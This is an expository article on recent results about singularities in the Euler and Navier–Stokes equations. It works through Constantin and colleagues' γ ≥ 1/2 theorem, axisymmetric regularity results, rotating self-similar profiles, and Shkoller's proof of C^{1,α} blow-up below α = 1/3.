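Chen and Hou's proof of blow-up beside a wall settles the stable cylinder scenario. The proof starts from their own numerical profile and does not cover the unstable profiles. For the CCF equation, Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that a proof based on the unstable profile with γ ≈ 1.61 was in preparation.

The same paper listed a fluid without walls as a key remaining challenge. A year later, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, presented a candidate singularity for the unforced Euler equations in the whole space. It is axisymmetric and has γ = 0.5, the lowest value that the February theorem allows. When they optimised the exponent instead of fixing it, the result was close to 0.5.

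Previous attempts had usually assumed a mirror symmetry along the axis, but the optimiser never converged under that assumption. Ganeshram and colleagues dropped it and let the blow-up travel along the axis at an unknown speed. This motion makes no difference to an exact solution, since an observer can move along with the blow-up, but allowing it made the optimisation much easier. They also varied the strength with which the flow carries its vorticity, from zero to the full value in the Euler equations. Earlier simulations had followed a blow-up through time at up to 30 percent of full strength but lost it at 40 percent. The network found profiles over the whole range. The simulations may therefore have lost the blow-up only because its profile had become too unstable for them to reach.

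The evidence for this candidate is weaker than for the cylinder profiles. Once the network was converted into simpler functions suitable for a proof, the bound on its largest residual was about $10^{-3}$, compared with $10^{-7}$ or less at the cylinder wall, although the residuals are scaled differently in the two calculations. The candidate's stability is also uncertain. Ganeshram and colleagues found that small disturbances decay in most of the region, and they hope to prove that the profile is stable. Such a proof would contradict the DeepMind collaboration's expectation that blow-ups without walls are unstable. The difficulty lies at two points where the rescaled flow is nearly at rest and so does not carry disturbances away quickly. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), reduces the proof to a long but finite list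 of inequalities. A computer still has to verify them with guaranteed error bounds, and some may need a more accurate profile or a sharper estimate.

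## The theorem that limits self-similar blow-up

A small correction can turn an Euler profile into a Navier–Stokes blow-up only if friction fades as the blow-up approaches, which depends on the similarity exponent γ. In February 2026, Constantin and colleagues proved that friction cannot fade for a smooth, axisymmetric profile in a domain without walls.

### Why one half is the dividing line

Viscosity adds the term $\nu\,\Delta\omega$ to the right side of the vorticity equation. In a self-similar flow the vorticity is of size $1/(T-t)$ and varies over a distance of $(T-t)^{\gamma}$. The operator Δ differentiates twice in space, and each differentiation divides by that distance, so the viscous term is of size $\nu(T-t)^{-1-2\gamma}$. All the other terms are of size $(T-t)^{-2}$. The ratio is therefore

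$$\frac{\nu\,(T-t)^{-1-2\gamma}}{(T-t)^{-2}} = \nu\,(T-t)^{1-2\gamma}.$$

Suppose that $T-t = 10^{-6}$, in units that make the profile's own values about 1.

| γ | Size of viscosity relative to the other terms | As blow-up approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 0.063ν | falls to zero |
| 0.5 | ν | stays constant |
| 1 | 1,000,000ν | grows without limit |

Friction fades only if γ is below 1/2.

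Circulation scales with the same power of $T-t$. Around a loop as wide as the shape, it is roughly speed times length, or $(T-t)^{\gamma-1}\,(T-t)^{\gamma} = (T-t)^{2\gamma-1}$. With γ = 0.4, it grows about 16-fold between $T-t=1$ and $T-t=10^{-6}$, and it keeps growing. But a frictionless fluid conserves the circulation around any loop that moves with it, so the fluid entering the core would have to bring ever more circulation from outside. Circulation has the same units as viscosity, length squared divided by time, which is why the exponent 1/2 is special even for a fluid with no viscosity.

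### The precedent in compressible fluids

For gases, mathematicians had already used blow-up in the Euler equations to prove blow-up in Navier–Stokes. In *On the implosion of a three dimensional compressible fluid* (2019), Merle, Raphaël and colleagues constructed smooth starting flows of finite energy in which a gas rushes towards a central point, where its density and speed become infinite at the same moment. They built these flows from smooth self-similar implosions of a frictionless gas. In the rescaled equations for a viscous gas, the friction term carries a factor that decays to zero, so they could treat friction as a small disturbance all the way to blow-up.

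Smoothness was essential to this argument. Most self-similar implosions are not smooth at the surface from which sound can only just reach the center before the blow-up. The smooth ones exist only for a discrete set of speeds, as with the Burgers profiles. They have finitely many unstable directions, and a suitable starting flow avoids them all.

Merle and colleagues required the gas's density to fall to zero at large distances. In *Smooth imploding solutions for 3D compressible fluids* (2022), Buckmaster, Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano showed that a viscous gas such as oxygen or nitrogen can implode even if its density approaches a positive constant far away. Buckmaster and Gómez-Serrano also worked on the neural-network search.

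In these gas implosions, friction fades even though γ is above 1/2, because the gas becomes denser. Constantin and colleagues describe the implosions as having γ below 1/2, but for oxygen and nitrogen the lengths shrink roughly like $(T-t)^{0.84}$. At constant density, the ratio would be about 12,000ν at $T-t=10^{-6}$, and rising. But the acceleration caused by friction is inversely proportional to the density, which grows roughly like $(T-t)^{-0.80}$. By the same moment the density has increased by a factor of about 65,000, which reduces the ratio to about 0.18ν. An incompressible fluid keeps the same density, so friction can fade only if γ is below 1/2.

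### Limits from energy, stagnation points and friction

Conservation of energy rules out values of γ below 2/5. The core of a self-similar blow-up has a volume of about $(T-t)^{3\gamma}$ and a squared speed of about $(T-t)^{2\gamma-2}$, so its kinetic energy is about $(T-t)^{5\gamma-2}$. If γ were below 2/5, this energy would become infinite as t approaches T, but a smooth frictionless flow conserves its energy.

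Constantin and colleagues proved the bound γ ≥ 2/5 without assuming that a profile exists. Their theorem requires finite energy, a starting vorticity with continuous first derivatives, and a vorticity gradient that never exceeds a constant times $(T-t)^{-1-\gamma}$. The proof estimates how fast the flow can stretch the vorticity at a point. Vorticity within a distance $R$ contributes at most a constant times $R$ times the steepest gradient. The fluid farther away contributes at most a constant times $R^{-5/2}$ times the square root of the energy. The best choice of $R$ limits the stretching rate to a constant times

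$$(T-t)^{-5(1+\gamma)/7}.$$

If γ is below 2/5, this power grows more slowly than $1/(T-t)$, so its integral up to time $T$ is finite and the vorticity cannot become infinite. That left only the narrow range 2/5 ≤ γ < 1/2, where an Euler blow-up could have finite energy and the effect of friction could fade.

To study this window, we can watch the flow through a microscope whose magnification increases as the shape shrinks. The shape then stands still, and a particle at the magnified position $y$ moves with velocity

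$$V(y) = \gamma y + U(y).$$

The term $\gamma y$ is the outward drift that the increasing magnification produces. $V$ is zero wherever the fluid moves inward exactly as fast as the shape shrinks. The center is always such a stagnation point. A profile has the outgoing property if there are finitely many stagnation points and no particle near any of them moves closer to it in the magnified picture. Elgindi's survey lists a stronger version of this property as one of two fundamental assumptions for proving that profiles exist.

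Constantin and colleagues proved that every nontrivial $C^2$ profile with the outgoing property and the usual decay at large distances has γ ≥ 1/2. ($C^2$ means that the velocity has continuous second derivatives.) When the vorticity is nonzero at a stagnation point, the reason is short. At that point the profile equation reduces to

$$\Omega = S\,\Omega,$$

where $S$ is the symmetric matrix of the flow's stretching rates. One of its three rates, the one along the vorticity, is therefore 1. The three rates add up to zero because the fluid is incompressible, so the other two add up to −1 and at least one of them is −1/2 or lower. In that direction the fluid approaches the stagnation point at a rate of at least 1/2, while the magnification carries it away at the rate γ. The outgoing property requires the second rate to be at least as large as the first, so γ ≥ 1/2. If the vorticity is zero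 at every stagnation point, a longer argument gives the same bound by tracing particles backwards to these points.

Proposition 3.1 of the paper concerns the Navier–Stokes equations themselves and limits γ from the other side. It assumes a viscous flow with a core of width about $(T-t)^{\gamma}$ whose vorticity is about as large as in a self-similar blow-up, and with more regular vorticity outside the core. If such a flow blows up, then γ ≤ 1/2. The proof uses a standard criterion, that a viscous flow remains smooth as long as

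$$\int_0^T \left(\int |\omega|^2\,dx\right)^{2} dt < \infty.$$

In the core, the inner integral is about $(T-t)^{3\gamma-2}$. Its square has a finite integral over time exactly when γ is above 1/2, so a blow-up with such an exponent would contradict the criterion.

### The proof for smooth axisymmetric profiles

For axisymmetric flows, Constantin and colleagues proved that γ ≥ 1/2 without assuming the outgoing property. Their Theorem 4.5 applies to every $C^2$ axisymmetric profile in the whole space that is not zero everywhere, vanishes at the center, grows more slowly than distance, and decays far away as self-similarity requires.

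The proof shows that if γ is below 1/2, the fluid cannot be moving at all. If the profile is exact, the self-similar formula describes an Euler flow at every time before the blow-up. We can therefore follow any particle back in time indefinitely in the magnified picture.

1. *The particle stays in a bounded region.* Far from the center, $U$ is small compared with $\gamma y$, so every particle there moves outward. Followed backwards, it moves inward, and once it is within a certain radius it never leaves. A particle that is off the axis also never reaches it, because fluid on the axis can only move along the axis.

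2. *There is no swirl.* The circle of fluid that passes through the particle and is centered on the axis remains such a circle, and its circulation is 2π times its radius $r$ times the swirl $u_\theta$. Since the fluid conserves circulation, $r u_\theta$ is constant. If $R$ and $U_\theta$ are the magnified radius and swirl, then
$$r\,u_\theta = (T-t)^{2\gamma-1}\,R\,U_\theta.$$
   In the distant past $T-t$ is huge, and with γ below 1/2 the power in front is close to zero. For γ = 0.4 it is 1/100 when $T-t$ is $10^{10}$, and 1/10,000 when $T-t$ is $10^{20}$. The product $R\,U_\theta$ stays bounded because the particle stays in a bounded region. The constant on the left must therefore be zero. This holds for every particle, so the swirl is zero everywhere.

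3. *There is no other vorticity.* A frictionless flow without swirl conserves the vorticity of each vortex ring divided by its radius. In magnified terms,
$$\frac{\omega_\theta}{r} = (T-t)^{-1-\gamma}\,\frac{\Omega_\theta}{R}.$$
   The power again tends to zero in the distant past. The quotient $\Omega_\theta/R$ stays bounded even near the axis, because $\Omega_\theta$ is zero on the axis and, for a $C^2$ velocity, increases at most in proportion to $R$. The left side must therefore be zero too.

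4. *There is no motion.* An incompressible flow without vorticity whose velocity gradients vanish at large distances has the same velocity everywhere. The velocity at the center is zero, so it is zero everywhere. This contradicts the assumption that the profile is nontrivial.

Only the second step uses γ < 1/2. A smooth axisymmetric profile without swirl is therefore impossible for any positive γ.

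Symmetry keeps the circle in the second step from becoming tangled. In a general flow, a loop that we follow backwards can become extremely long in the magnified picture. The circulation around it can then grow enough to offset the small factor, so there is no contradiction.

A related result, Theorem 4.3, shows that γ must be exactly 1/2 if a circle of fluid with nonzero swirl keeps the same radius and height in the magnified picture. The circle's magnified and actual circulations are then both constant, so the factor between them, $(T-t)^{2\gamma-1}$, must also be constant, which is possible only if γ = 1/2.

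### The press account and the candidates at the wall

The theorem covers only blow-ups that keep one smooth shape in the whole space, so it does not exclude other kinds of axisymmetric blow-up. Scientific American described it too broadly, reporting that "practically any" axisymmetric Euler blow-up would fail to carry over to Navier–Stokes and that friction would prevent the infinity from forming. *Self-Similar Solutions of the Two-Dimensional Incompressible Euler Equation from Large Initial Data* (2026) more accurately describes the work as having "ruled out a range of scaling parameters".

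The claim about friction also needs qualification. When γ is at least 1/2, friction does not fade, so a viscous blow-up cannot be constructed by treating friction as a vanishing correction. If γ is above 1/2, Proposition 3.1 also rules out a viscous blow-up that approximately follows the same profile. At exactly 1/2, friction stays in fixed proportion to the other terms, and an Euler profile alone does not determine what a viscous fluid would do. The phrase "practically any" is reasonable only for the smooth self-similar profiles that a whole-space version of the numerical search would look for.

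The theorem does not cover the candidates that the neural networks had already found, because their limiting profile is a flow beside a flat wall, not around an axis. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that these candidates are true Euler blow-ups.

Even so, their exponents are far too high for viscosity to become negligible. At $T-t=10^{-6}$ the viscosity ratio is between roughly $10^{20}\nu$ and $10^{29}\nu$. This was clear from the exponents alone. The February theorem also showed that removing the wall would not help as long as the profile remained smooth, axisymmetric and exactly self-similar.

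### What the theorem leaves open

A blow-up can escape the theorem if at least one of its assumptions fails.

- *Walls.* *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) treats Chen and Hou's theorem for a cylinder and a whole-space theorem as answers to different versions of the Euler problem.
- *Rough velocities.* If the velocity is only $C^{1,\alpha}$, the quotient in the third step of the proof can be infinite at the axis. *Self-similar blow-up solutions of $d$-dimensional incompressible Euler equations with $C^{1,\left(1-2/d\right)-}$ velocity* (2026) describes several such blow-ups. Shkoller's is not self-similar, whereas Jiajie Chen's is. They do not necessarily bring Navier–Stokes closer. In part II of Chen's *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler* (2026), γ is about 1/ε for a small number ε, which is far above 1/2.
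- *Discretely self-similar flows.* The theorem assumes a shape that stays fixed under magnification, and these flows have one that changes and returns periodically. If such a flow is axisymmetric and remains uniformly smooth throughout the cycle, the proof should still work, because the magnified quantities remain bounded. Without axial symmetry, that argument is not available.
- *Flows with neither axial symmetry nor the outgoing property.* For these, the energy bound leaves the window 2/5 ≤ γ < 1/2 open.
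- *Forcing.* An outside force can change the circulation, which removes the conservation law on which the second step depends.

The forced Navier–Stokes blow-ups of autumn 2026 used the last of these possibilities. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), the maximum speed near the blow-up is at least a constant times $(T-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2}$, where δ is positive. A self-similar flow with γ = (1−δ)/2, which is just below 1/2 when δ is small, would have the same growth. Within a distance ρ of the blow-up point and a time ρ² before the blow-up, the force is smaller than any power of ρ as ρ tends to zero.

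### Axisymmetric flows with viscosity

The February theorem restricts frictionless profiles, but it does not rule out a viscous flow that shrinks at a rate below 1/2 while its shape keeps changing. In September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026, *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length*) ruled out this behavior for a large class of axisymmetric flows without assuming self-similarity.

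Their theorem involves a length $\ell(t)$, which plays the part of the width $(T-t)^{\gamma}$. It must never increase, must tend to zero at time $T$, and must remain large enough that

$$\frac{T-t}{\ell(t)^2} \to 0.$$

A further condition prevents $\ell$ from changing too abruptly: its value at twice the remaining time can be at most a constant multiple of its present value. They call such an $\ell$ an Euler length, because at that scale friction fades and the flow should behave like a frictionless one. Every power $(T-t)^{\gamma}$ with 0 < γ < 1/2 qualifies, and so does $(T-t)^{1/2}$ multiplied by a small positive power of the logarithm of $1/(T-t)$. Suppose that an unforced axisymmetric Navier–Stokes flow is smooth before time $T$ and that in a fixed ball around the possible blow-up point

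$$|u| \le C\,\frac{\ell(t)}{T-t}, \qquad |\nabla^2 u| \le \frac{C}{(T-t)\,\ell(t)}$$

for some constant $C$. Then the speed stays bounded near that point up to and including time $T$, so there is no blow-up there.

An axisymmetric viscous flow cannot blow up if its velocity and the velocity's second derivatives both stay bounded under magnification. This also applies to discretely self-similar flows that meet these conditions. A viscous blow-up built from a frictionless one would therefore have to develop detail much finer than its overall width, or magnified speeds that grow without limit.

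The proof adapts the February argument. A viscous fluid does not conserve circulation, but in an axisymmetric flow friction cannot create a new maximum of $r u_\theta$, so this quantity stays bounded near the possible blow-up. Magnification multiplies it by $(T-t)/\ell^2$, which tends to zero, so the swirl disappears in the limit. For $\ell=(T-t)^{0.4}$ the factor is again about 0.063 at $T-t=10^{-6}$. The ring vorticity then disappears too, for much the same reason as before, leaving velocity gradients too weak to produce a blow-up.

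Earlier work had already excluded axisymmetric blow-ups in which the speed is at most a constant times $(T-t)^{-1/2}$. The September theorem also excludes many in which the speed grows faster, but whether an unforced axisymmetric Navier–Stokes flow can blow up remains open. Constantin and colleagues do not know how to prove their result without assuming axisymmetry when $\ell=(T-t)^{\gamma}$ and γ is between 2/5 and 1/2.

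The same paper strengthens the February theorem. The profile now only needs to be continuous, rather than $C^2$, provided that its ring vorticity is Hölder continuous (the condition that $C^{1,\alpha}$ places on first derivatives) and that this vorticity divided by the radius stays bounded in every bounded region. The theorem also no longer needs the decay assumption, as long as the velocity grows more slowly than distance. Roughness alone therefore does not exempt a profile from the theorem. If a rough axisymmetric profile has γ below 1/2 and meets the other conditions, its vorticity divided by the radius must be unbounded near the axis.

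*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), a companion paper, applies the method to the forced blow-up that OpenAI had just announced. OpenAI's flow is exactly axisymmetric in a core of radius proportional to $(T-t)^{1/2}$, but not everywhere outside it. Near the blow-up, the flow shrinks more slowly along the axis than across it, and its typical height is $(T-t)^{1/2-h}$, where $h$ is a positive number below 1/100. Averaged around the axis, its radial speed is at most about $(T-t)^{-1/2}$, while its axial speed and swirl can reach $(T-t)^{-1/2-h}$. The paper proves that, for any $h$ between 0 and 1/2, a fully axisymmetric flow with these bounds, and matching bounds on its first and second derivatives, cannot blow up if the force and its first two space derivatives stay bounded.

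They then allowed the flow outside the core to be asymmetric, but required the force to be real analytic in space. A real analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in any small region determine it throughout a connected domain. Such a force makes the velocity analytic too. Since the velocity is symmetric in the core, it must be symmetric throughout the ball. The result for fully axisymmetric flows therefore rules out a blow-up.

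The force in OpenAI's construction therefore can neither vanish near the blow-up point nor be analytic there. This does not affect the construction's status as an answer to the Clay problem, since statements C and D require only a smooth force. But switching off the force near the blow-up point while keeping the same symmetric core and bounds cannot produce an unforced blow-up.

### Shapes that rotate as they shrink

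At γ = 1/2, friction and the other terms stay in balance, so a viscous flow could in principle have its own exact profile, and Leray proposed looking for one. In 1996, Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák proved that none exists if the integral of $|U|^3$ over space is finite. In 1998, Tai-Peng Tsai extended the result to profiles that decay more slowly. Both proofs use a combination of pressure and velocity that cannot have a maximum inside the fluid unless it is constant.

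The mathematician Grigori Perelman suggested a more general possibility, in which the shape also rotates as it shrinks. If $s=-\log(T-t)$ and $Q_{as}$ is the rotation through the angle $as$ about a fixed axis, such a flow has the form

$$u(x,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-t}}\;Q_{as}\,U\!\left(\frac{Q_{as}^{-1}\,x}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right).$$

The number $a$ sets the rate of rotation. With $a=1$, the shape makes one full turn each time it shrinks by a factor of about 23. Rotation adds terms that make the maximum argument fail. The conjecture that no such flow exists remained open for every nonzero $a$.

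In July 2026, Pineau and Vicol (2026), in *On rotated backwards self-similar solutions of the incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, settled the conjecture for very slow and very fast rotation. They assumed a $C^2$ profile and the bound

$$|u(x,t)| \le \frac{C}{|x|+\sqrt{T-t}}.$$

For each constant $C$ there are then two positive thresholds, and the profile must be zero if $|a|$ is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. Whether it must also be zero between the thresholds is an open question.

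For slow rotation, a certain weighted average of the squared vorticity is at most a constant times $|a|$. If $a$ is small enough, too little vorticity remains near the center to sustain a profile. Very fast rotation forces the profile to be almost axisymmetric, and the same kind of estimate shows that the vorticity is too small.

Pineau and Vicol also considered discretely self-similar viscous flows, which repeat their shape each time they shrink by a factor λ. They showed that, with the same bound on the speed, the flow must be zero if 1 < λ < $\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0 > 1$ depends on $C$. Dongho Chae and Jörg Wolf had proved this in 2017 by an indirect argument that gave no explicit estimates. Pineau and Vicol showed that the flow must also be zero if it rotates slowly between repetitions and λ is close to 1. For fast rotation, their result requires 1 < λ < $\lambda_0^{1/(1+a^2)}$,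 and this upper limit gets closer to 1 as $|a|$ increases.

The last theorem also covers flows that are only approximately self-similar. It assumes the same bound on the speed near a point and a bounded pressure in a shell around that point. If the flow is close enough to self-similar at a single moment sufficiently near $T$, it does not blow up there. A viscous blow-up that satisfies these bounds must therefore keep changing its magnified shape at a definite rate until $T$.

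## Blow-up proofs built by hand from rough starting flows

The February theorem does not apply to flows whose velocity is rough enough. In 2019, Elgindi proved that such flows can blow up without a wall, in a paper that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2021. The proof covers axisymmetric flows without swirl whose velocity is $C^{1,\alpha}$, but only if α is very small. In March 2026, Shkoller proved blow-up for every α below 1/3. Other theorems rule out blow-up at 1/3 and above if the flow has finite energy, so the question is now settled for flows of this kind.

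### Why blow-up stops at 1/3

A smooth axisymmetric flow without swirl cannot blow up, because each vortex ring keeps the same ratio $\omega_\theta/r$ of vorticity to radius, and this ratio is finite even at the axis. If the vorticity near the axis falls only like $r^{\alpha}$, the ratio is $r^{\alpha-1}$, which is infinite at the axis. With α = 1/10, a ring that starts at radius $10^{-6}$ has a ratio of about 250,000. Rings that start closer to the axis have larger ratios, so there is no limit to the vorticity they can acquire by widening to a given radius.

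Elgindi's proof relied on α being small. Jiajie Chen outlines the idea in part II of *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler*. After several changes of variable, the Euler equations reduce at each point to the toy equation for vortex growth, $\partial_t f = f^2$, plus an error proportional to α. A small enough error cannot stop the blow-up. But as α approaches 1/3, the neglected effects of pressure and distant fluid become as large as the effect that drives the blow-up, and the method fails.

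The theorems on the other side of the gap rest on a limit to how fast a ring can widen. The vorticity of a ring grows at the rate $u_r/r$, its outward speed divided by its radius, and the Biot–Savart law gives

$$\left|\frac{u_r}{r}\right|(x) \;\le\; C\int \frac{|\omega_\theta/r|(y)}{|x-y|^{2}}\,dy .$$

The right side stays bounded if the cube of $\omega_\theta/r$ has a finite integral over space, with a little to spare. The fluid carries the ratio along unchanged and preserves volume, so this integral keeps its starting value forever. The growth rate then stays bounded too, and the vorticity can grow at most exponentially. Near the axis the integral of the cube behaves like

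$$\int_0 r^{3(\alpha-1)}\,r\,dr,$$

which is finite exactly when α is above 1/3.

Xavier Saint-Raymond in 1994 and Raphaël Danchin in 2007 proved theorems that exclude blow-up in this range. At α = 1/3 the integral diverges, but only logarithmically. Feng Shao, Dongyi Wei and Zhifei Zhang showed that finite-energy flows do not blow up there either, and Chen independently reached the same result for vorticity confined to a bounded region.

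That left open the values of α between Elgindi's small α and 1/3. Theodore Drivas and Elgindi had found that, in a simplified model, growth and the motion that carries vorticity away from the axis balance at α = 1/3. *Self-similar blow-up solutions of $d$-dimensional incompressible Euler equations with $C^{1,\left(1-2/d\right)-}$ velocity* quotes a published conjecture that blow-up occurs for every α below 1/3. Simulations by Thomas Hou and his colleague Zhang supported the conjecture up to α = 0.3 but could not reach values close to 1/3. Those values matter most because a flow that is $C^{1,\alpha}$ is also $C^{1,\beta}$ for every smaller β.

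### The clock and the driver

Shkoller's starting flow resembles a head-on collision of two smoke rings. Close to the axis and the center, its vorticity is

$$\omega_\theta \approx -\Gamma r^{\alpha} \ \text{ above the plane } z=0, \qquad \omega_\theta \approx +\Gamma r^{\alpha} \ \text{ below it.}$$

The positive number Γ sets the strength of the flow. The vorticity is zero in a region around the plane, and it decays fast enough at large distances for the energy to be finite. The rings push fluid along the axis towards the center from both sides, and it flows out sideways. By symmetry, the fluid at the center stays at rest.

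Most earlier proofs describe the flow at fixed places, but Shkoller follows the particles. The "clock" $J(t)$ starts at 1 and measures how far the flow has squeezed the fluid around the center. A very short piece of the axis at the center shrinks to $J^2$ times its original length, while a tiny disk around it widens by a factor of $1/J$. The volume stays the same, since $J^2\cdot(1/J)^2=1$. When $J=0.1$, the fluid at the center is 1/100 as thick and 10 times as wide as at the start. Blow-up happens when $J$ reaches zero.

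The "driver" is the rate of compression along the axis at the center,

$$D(t) = -\,\frac{\partial u_z}{\partial z}(0,0,t).$$

The length $J^2$ shrinks at the rate $D$, so $(J^2)' = -D J^2$, which gives

$$J' = -\tfrac12\,J\,D .$$

To turn this into an equation for $J$ alone, we need to know how $D$ depends on $J$. This is where the replacement of particles comes in. Near the center, the squeezing moves a particle from radius $R$ and height $Z$ to approximately

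$$r = \frac{R}{J}, \qquad z = J^2 Z .$$

If σ is a particle's present angle from the axis, as seen from the center, and $\sigma_0$ is its starting angle, then

$$\tan\sigma_0 = \frac{R}{Z} = J^3\,\frac{r}{z} = J^3\tan\sigma .$$

The compression comes mainly from vorticity at intermediate angles. When $J=0.1$, the particles at 45 degrees are ones that started about 0.06 degrees from the axis. By the time $J=0.01$, they have moved out towards the plane $z=0$, where they contribute little to the compression, and particles that started a thousand times closer to the axis have taken their place.

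Two factors determine the vorticity of the newly arrived particles. Their rings have widened by a factor of $1/J$, which increases the vorticity by the same factor. But they started at an angle of about $J^3$, where the vorticity was weaker by a factor of about $(J^3)^{\alpha}=J^{3\alpha}$. Together these give

$$D \approx 2\Gamma J^{3\alpha-1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad J' \approx -\Gamma J^{3\alpha},$$

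if we let Γ absorb a constant that depends on α.

### When the clock reaches zero

To solve the clock equation, differentiate $J^{1-3\alpha}$ with respect to time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}J^{1-3\alpha} = (1-3\alpha)\,J^{-3\alpha}J' = -(1-3\alpha)\,\Gamma .$$

The right side is constant. With $J(0)=1$, then,

$$J(t) = \bigl(1-(1-3\alpha)\Gamma t\bigr)^{1/(1-3\alpha)}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\Gamma(1-3\alpha)} .$$

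| α | $J(t)$ | Collapse time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | $(1-0.7\,\Gamma t)^{10/7}$ | about 1.43/Γ |
| 1/4 | $(1-\Gamma t/4)^{4}$ | 4/Γ |
| 3/10 | $(1-\Gamma t/10)^{10}$ | 10/Γ |
| 1/3 | $e^{-\Gamma t}$ | never |
| 2/5 | $(1+\Gamma t/5)^{-5}$ | never |

At α = 1/3 the equation is $J'=-\Gamma J$, and the clock decays exponentially without reaching zero. For larger α the incoming vorticity is so weak that the decay is slower still. Below 1/3, the driver is

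$$D = \frac{2}{(1-3\alpha)(T-t)},$$

or $8/(T-t)$ at α = 1/4. This is the $1/(T-t)$ growth of the toy equation, which is just fast enough to satisfy the Beale–Kato–Majda criterion for blow-up. Γ can have any positive value, since doubling it only halves the collapse time.

Ovidiu-Neculai Avadanei has used the clock in the other direction. Avadanei (2026), in *A Conditional Lagrangian Clock Barrier at the $C^{1,1/3}$ Threshold for Axisymmetric Euler*, shows that for α ≥ 1/3 the clock satisfies an inequality of the form

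$$J' \ge -B(t)\,J - C J^{3\alpha},$$

where $B$ has a finite integral over time. It follows that $J$ cannot reach zero in finite time, and at α = 1/3 the lower bound is exponential. The argument assumes that the flow keeps several geometric properties, which Avadanei establishes only for a short time after the start. It therefore excludes no blow-up that the older theorems had not already excluded, but it does explain the threshold from both sides with the same mechanism.

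### Why pressure does not stop the collapse

The clock equation so far describes a model in which particles follow the squeezing map exactly. In a real fluid, pressure also affects the driver. Differentiating the momentum equation along the axis gives, at the center,

$$D' = D^2 + \frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial z^2}.$$

Without pressure, the compression would obey the toy equation $D'=D^2$. But fluid arriving from both sides raises the pressure at the center, which makes the last term negative and slows the compression. Part of this term depends only on the flow at the center and equals $-\tfrac12 D^2$. The rest, Π, depends on the entire flow, so that

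$$D' = \tfrac12 D^2 + \Pi .$$

If Π were equal to $-\tfrac12 D^2$, it would cancel the growth completely. The proof therefore needs a number β below 1 for which

$$\Pi \ge -\beta\cdot\tfrac12 D^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad D' \ge \frac{1-\beta}{2}\,D^2 .$$

The driver then still grows at least as fast as in a slower version of the toy equation.

Shkoller first proves this for a simplified vorticity of the form $-a(|z|)\,r^{\alpha}$ above the plane, with the opposite sign below it. The function $a$ records how the vorticity varies along the axis. Computing Π directly would require an integral over all space involving every velocity gradient. Shkoller instead calculates $D'$ from the way the fluid carries its vorticity. This calculation involves only integrals along the axis, and comparing its result with the equation for $D'$ gives Π. If $a$ is never negative and never increases away from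 the center, then

$$\Pi \ge -\frac{1+3\alpha}{2}\cdot\tfrac12 D^2 .$$

The fraction $(1+3\alpha)/2$ is 7/8 at α = 1/4, so pressure from the rest of the flow can cancel at most 7/8 of the growth. At α = 1/3 the fraction is 1, and the estimate no longer guarantees any growth. The clock model has the same threshold. If $D$ followed the power law $2\Gamma J^{3\alpha-1}$ exactly, then $D'$ would be $\tfrac12(1-3\alpha)D^2$, so Π would cancel a fraction 3α of the growth. At α = 1/4 this is 3/4, which is below the limit of 7/8.

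Most of the paper transfers this estimate to the true Euler flow. Shkoller splits the motion into one part generated by the sharp vorticity near the axis and another by the smoother vorticity farther away. The smooth part changes the clock only by a bounded factor. The sharp part approaches the simple squeezing map as $J$ tends to zero, and the remaining errors are too small to eliminate the margin between β and 1. Shkoller's starting flow has vorticity at about 55 degrees from the axis, the angle at which vorticity contributes most to the compression and at which fluid has no weight in the pressure formula. This coincidence motivated the design, but the proof relies on the estimate for the whole flow.

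### The two theorems

For every α between 0 and 1/3 and every Γ > 0, the first theorem provides an explicit starting flow with finite energy and a $C^{1,\alpha}$ velocity. The resulting Euler flow blows up at the center at a finite time $T$. As $t$ approaches $T$, both the maximum vorticity and the driver $D$ lie between $c/(T-t)$ and $C/(T-t)$ for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. The clock lies between constant multiples of

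$$\bigl(\Gamma(T-t)\bigr)^{1/(1-3\alpha)} .$$

The second theorem states that the same happens for every starting flow close enough to the first. One may multiply the starting vorticity by $1+h(\sigma)$, where $h$ depends on the angle σ from the axis and has the form

$$h(\sigma) = (\sin\sigma)^{\eta}\,k(\sigma).$$

Here η is any fixed positive number, and $k$ must be small and no rougher than α allows. The blow-up therefore does not depend on one finely tuned starting flow.

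This stability holds only for changes that add no swirl, preserve the axial symmetry and leave the leading $r^{\alpha}$ behavior at the axis intact. Rounding off the vorticity near the axis removes that behavior and produces a smooth flow that never blows up, however narrow the rounded region is.

Shkoller has revised the proof since March. The stability argument ends in section 14 of the third version, compared with section 11 of an earlier one, but the rates of collapse are unchanged. In the acknowledgements, Shkoller credits a US National Science Foundation grant and doesn't mention any AI system.

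### The film and its changing cast

The changing cast in the film analogy that Scientific American reported corresponds to the formula $\tan\sigma_0=J^3\tan\sigma$. The region that drives the compression keeps roughly the same range of angles, but the particles in it come from ever closer to the axis.

The film corresponds to the function $a$, which may keep changing until the blow-up. In the core, a region of width about $J^2$, the vorticity has strength about $\Gamma J^{3\alpha-1}$. When we magnify distances by $1/J^2$, it has approximately the form $a(|z|)\,r^{\alpha}$. If $a$ settled on one fixed function, the core would look self-similar. Shkoller's proof requires only that $a$ is never negative and never increases away from the center, so it works whether or not $a$ settles.

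Squeezing drives the blow-up by widening the rings, which strengthens their vorticity. The article also suggested that the turnover of fluid was the origin of the blow-up, but in the equations turnover works against it because each new set of particles brings weaker starting vorticity. The weaker vorticity delays the collapse when α is below 1/3 and prevents it otherwise. Without the weakening factor $J^{3\alpha}$, the driver would be $2\Gamma/J$, and the clock would obey $J'=-\Gamma$ and reach zero at time 1/Γ for every α.

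The theorems show that the vorticity and the rate of compression become infinite, but they do not establish the infinite speed that the article mentioned. The typical speed in the core is about $D$ times $J^2$, which tends to zero because the core shrinks faster than the compression grows.

### Self-similar proofs reach the same threshold

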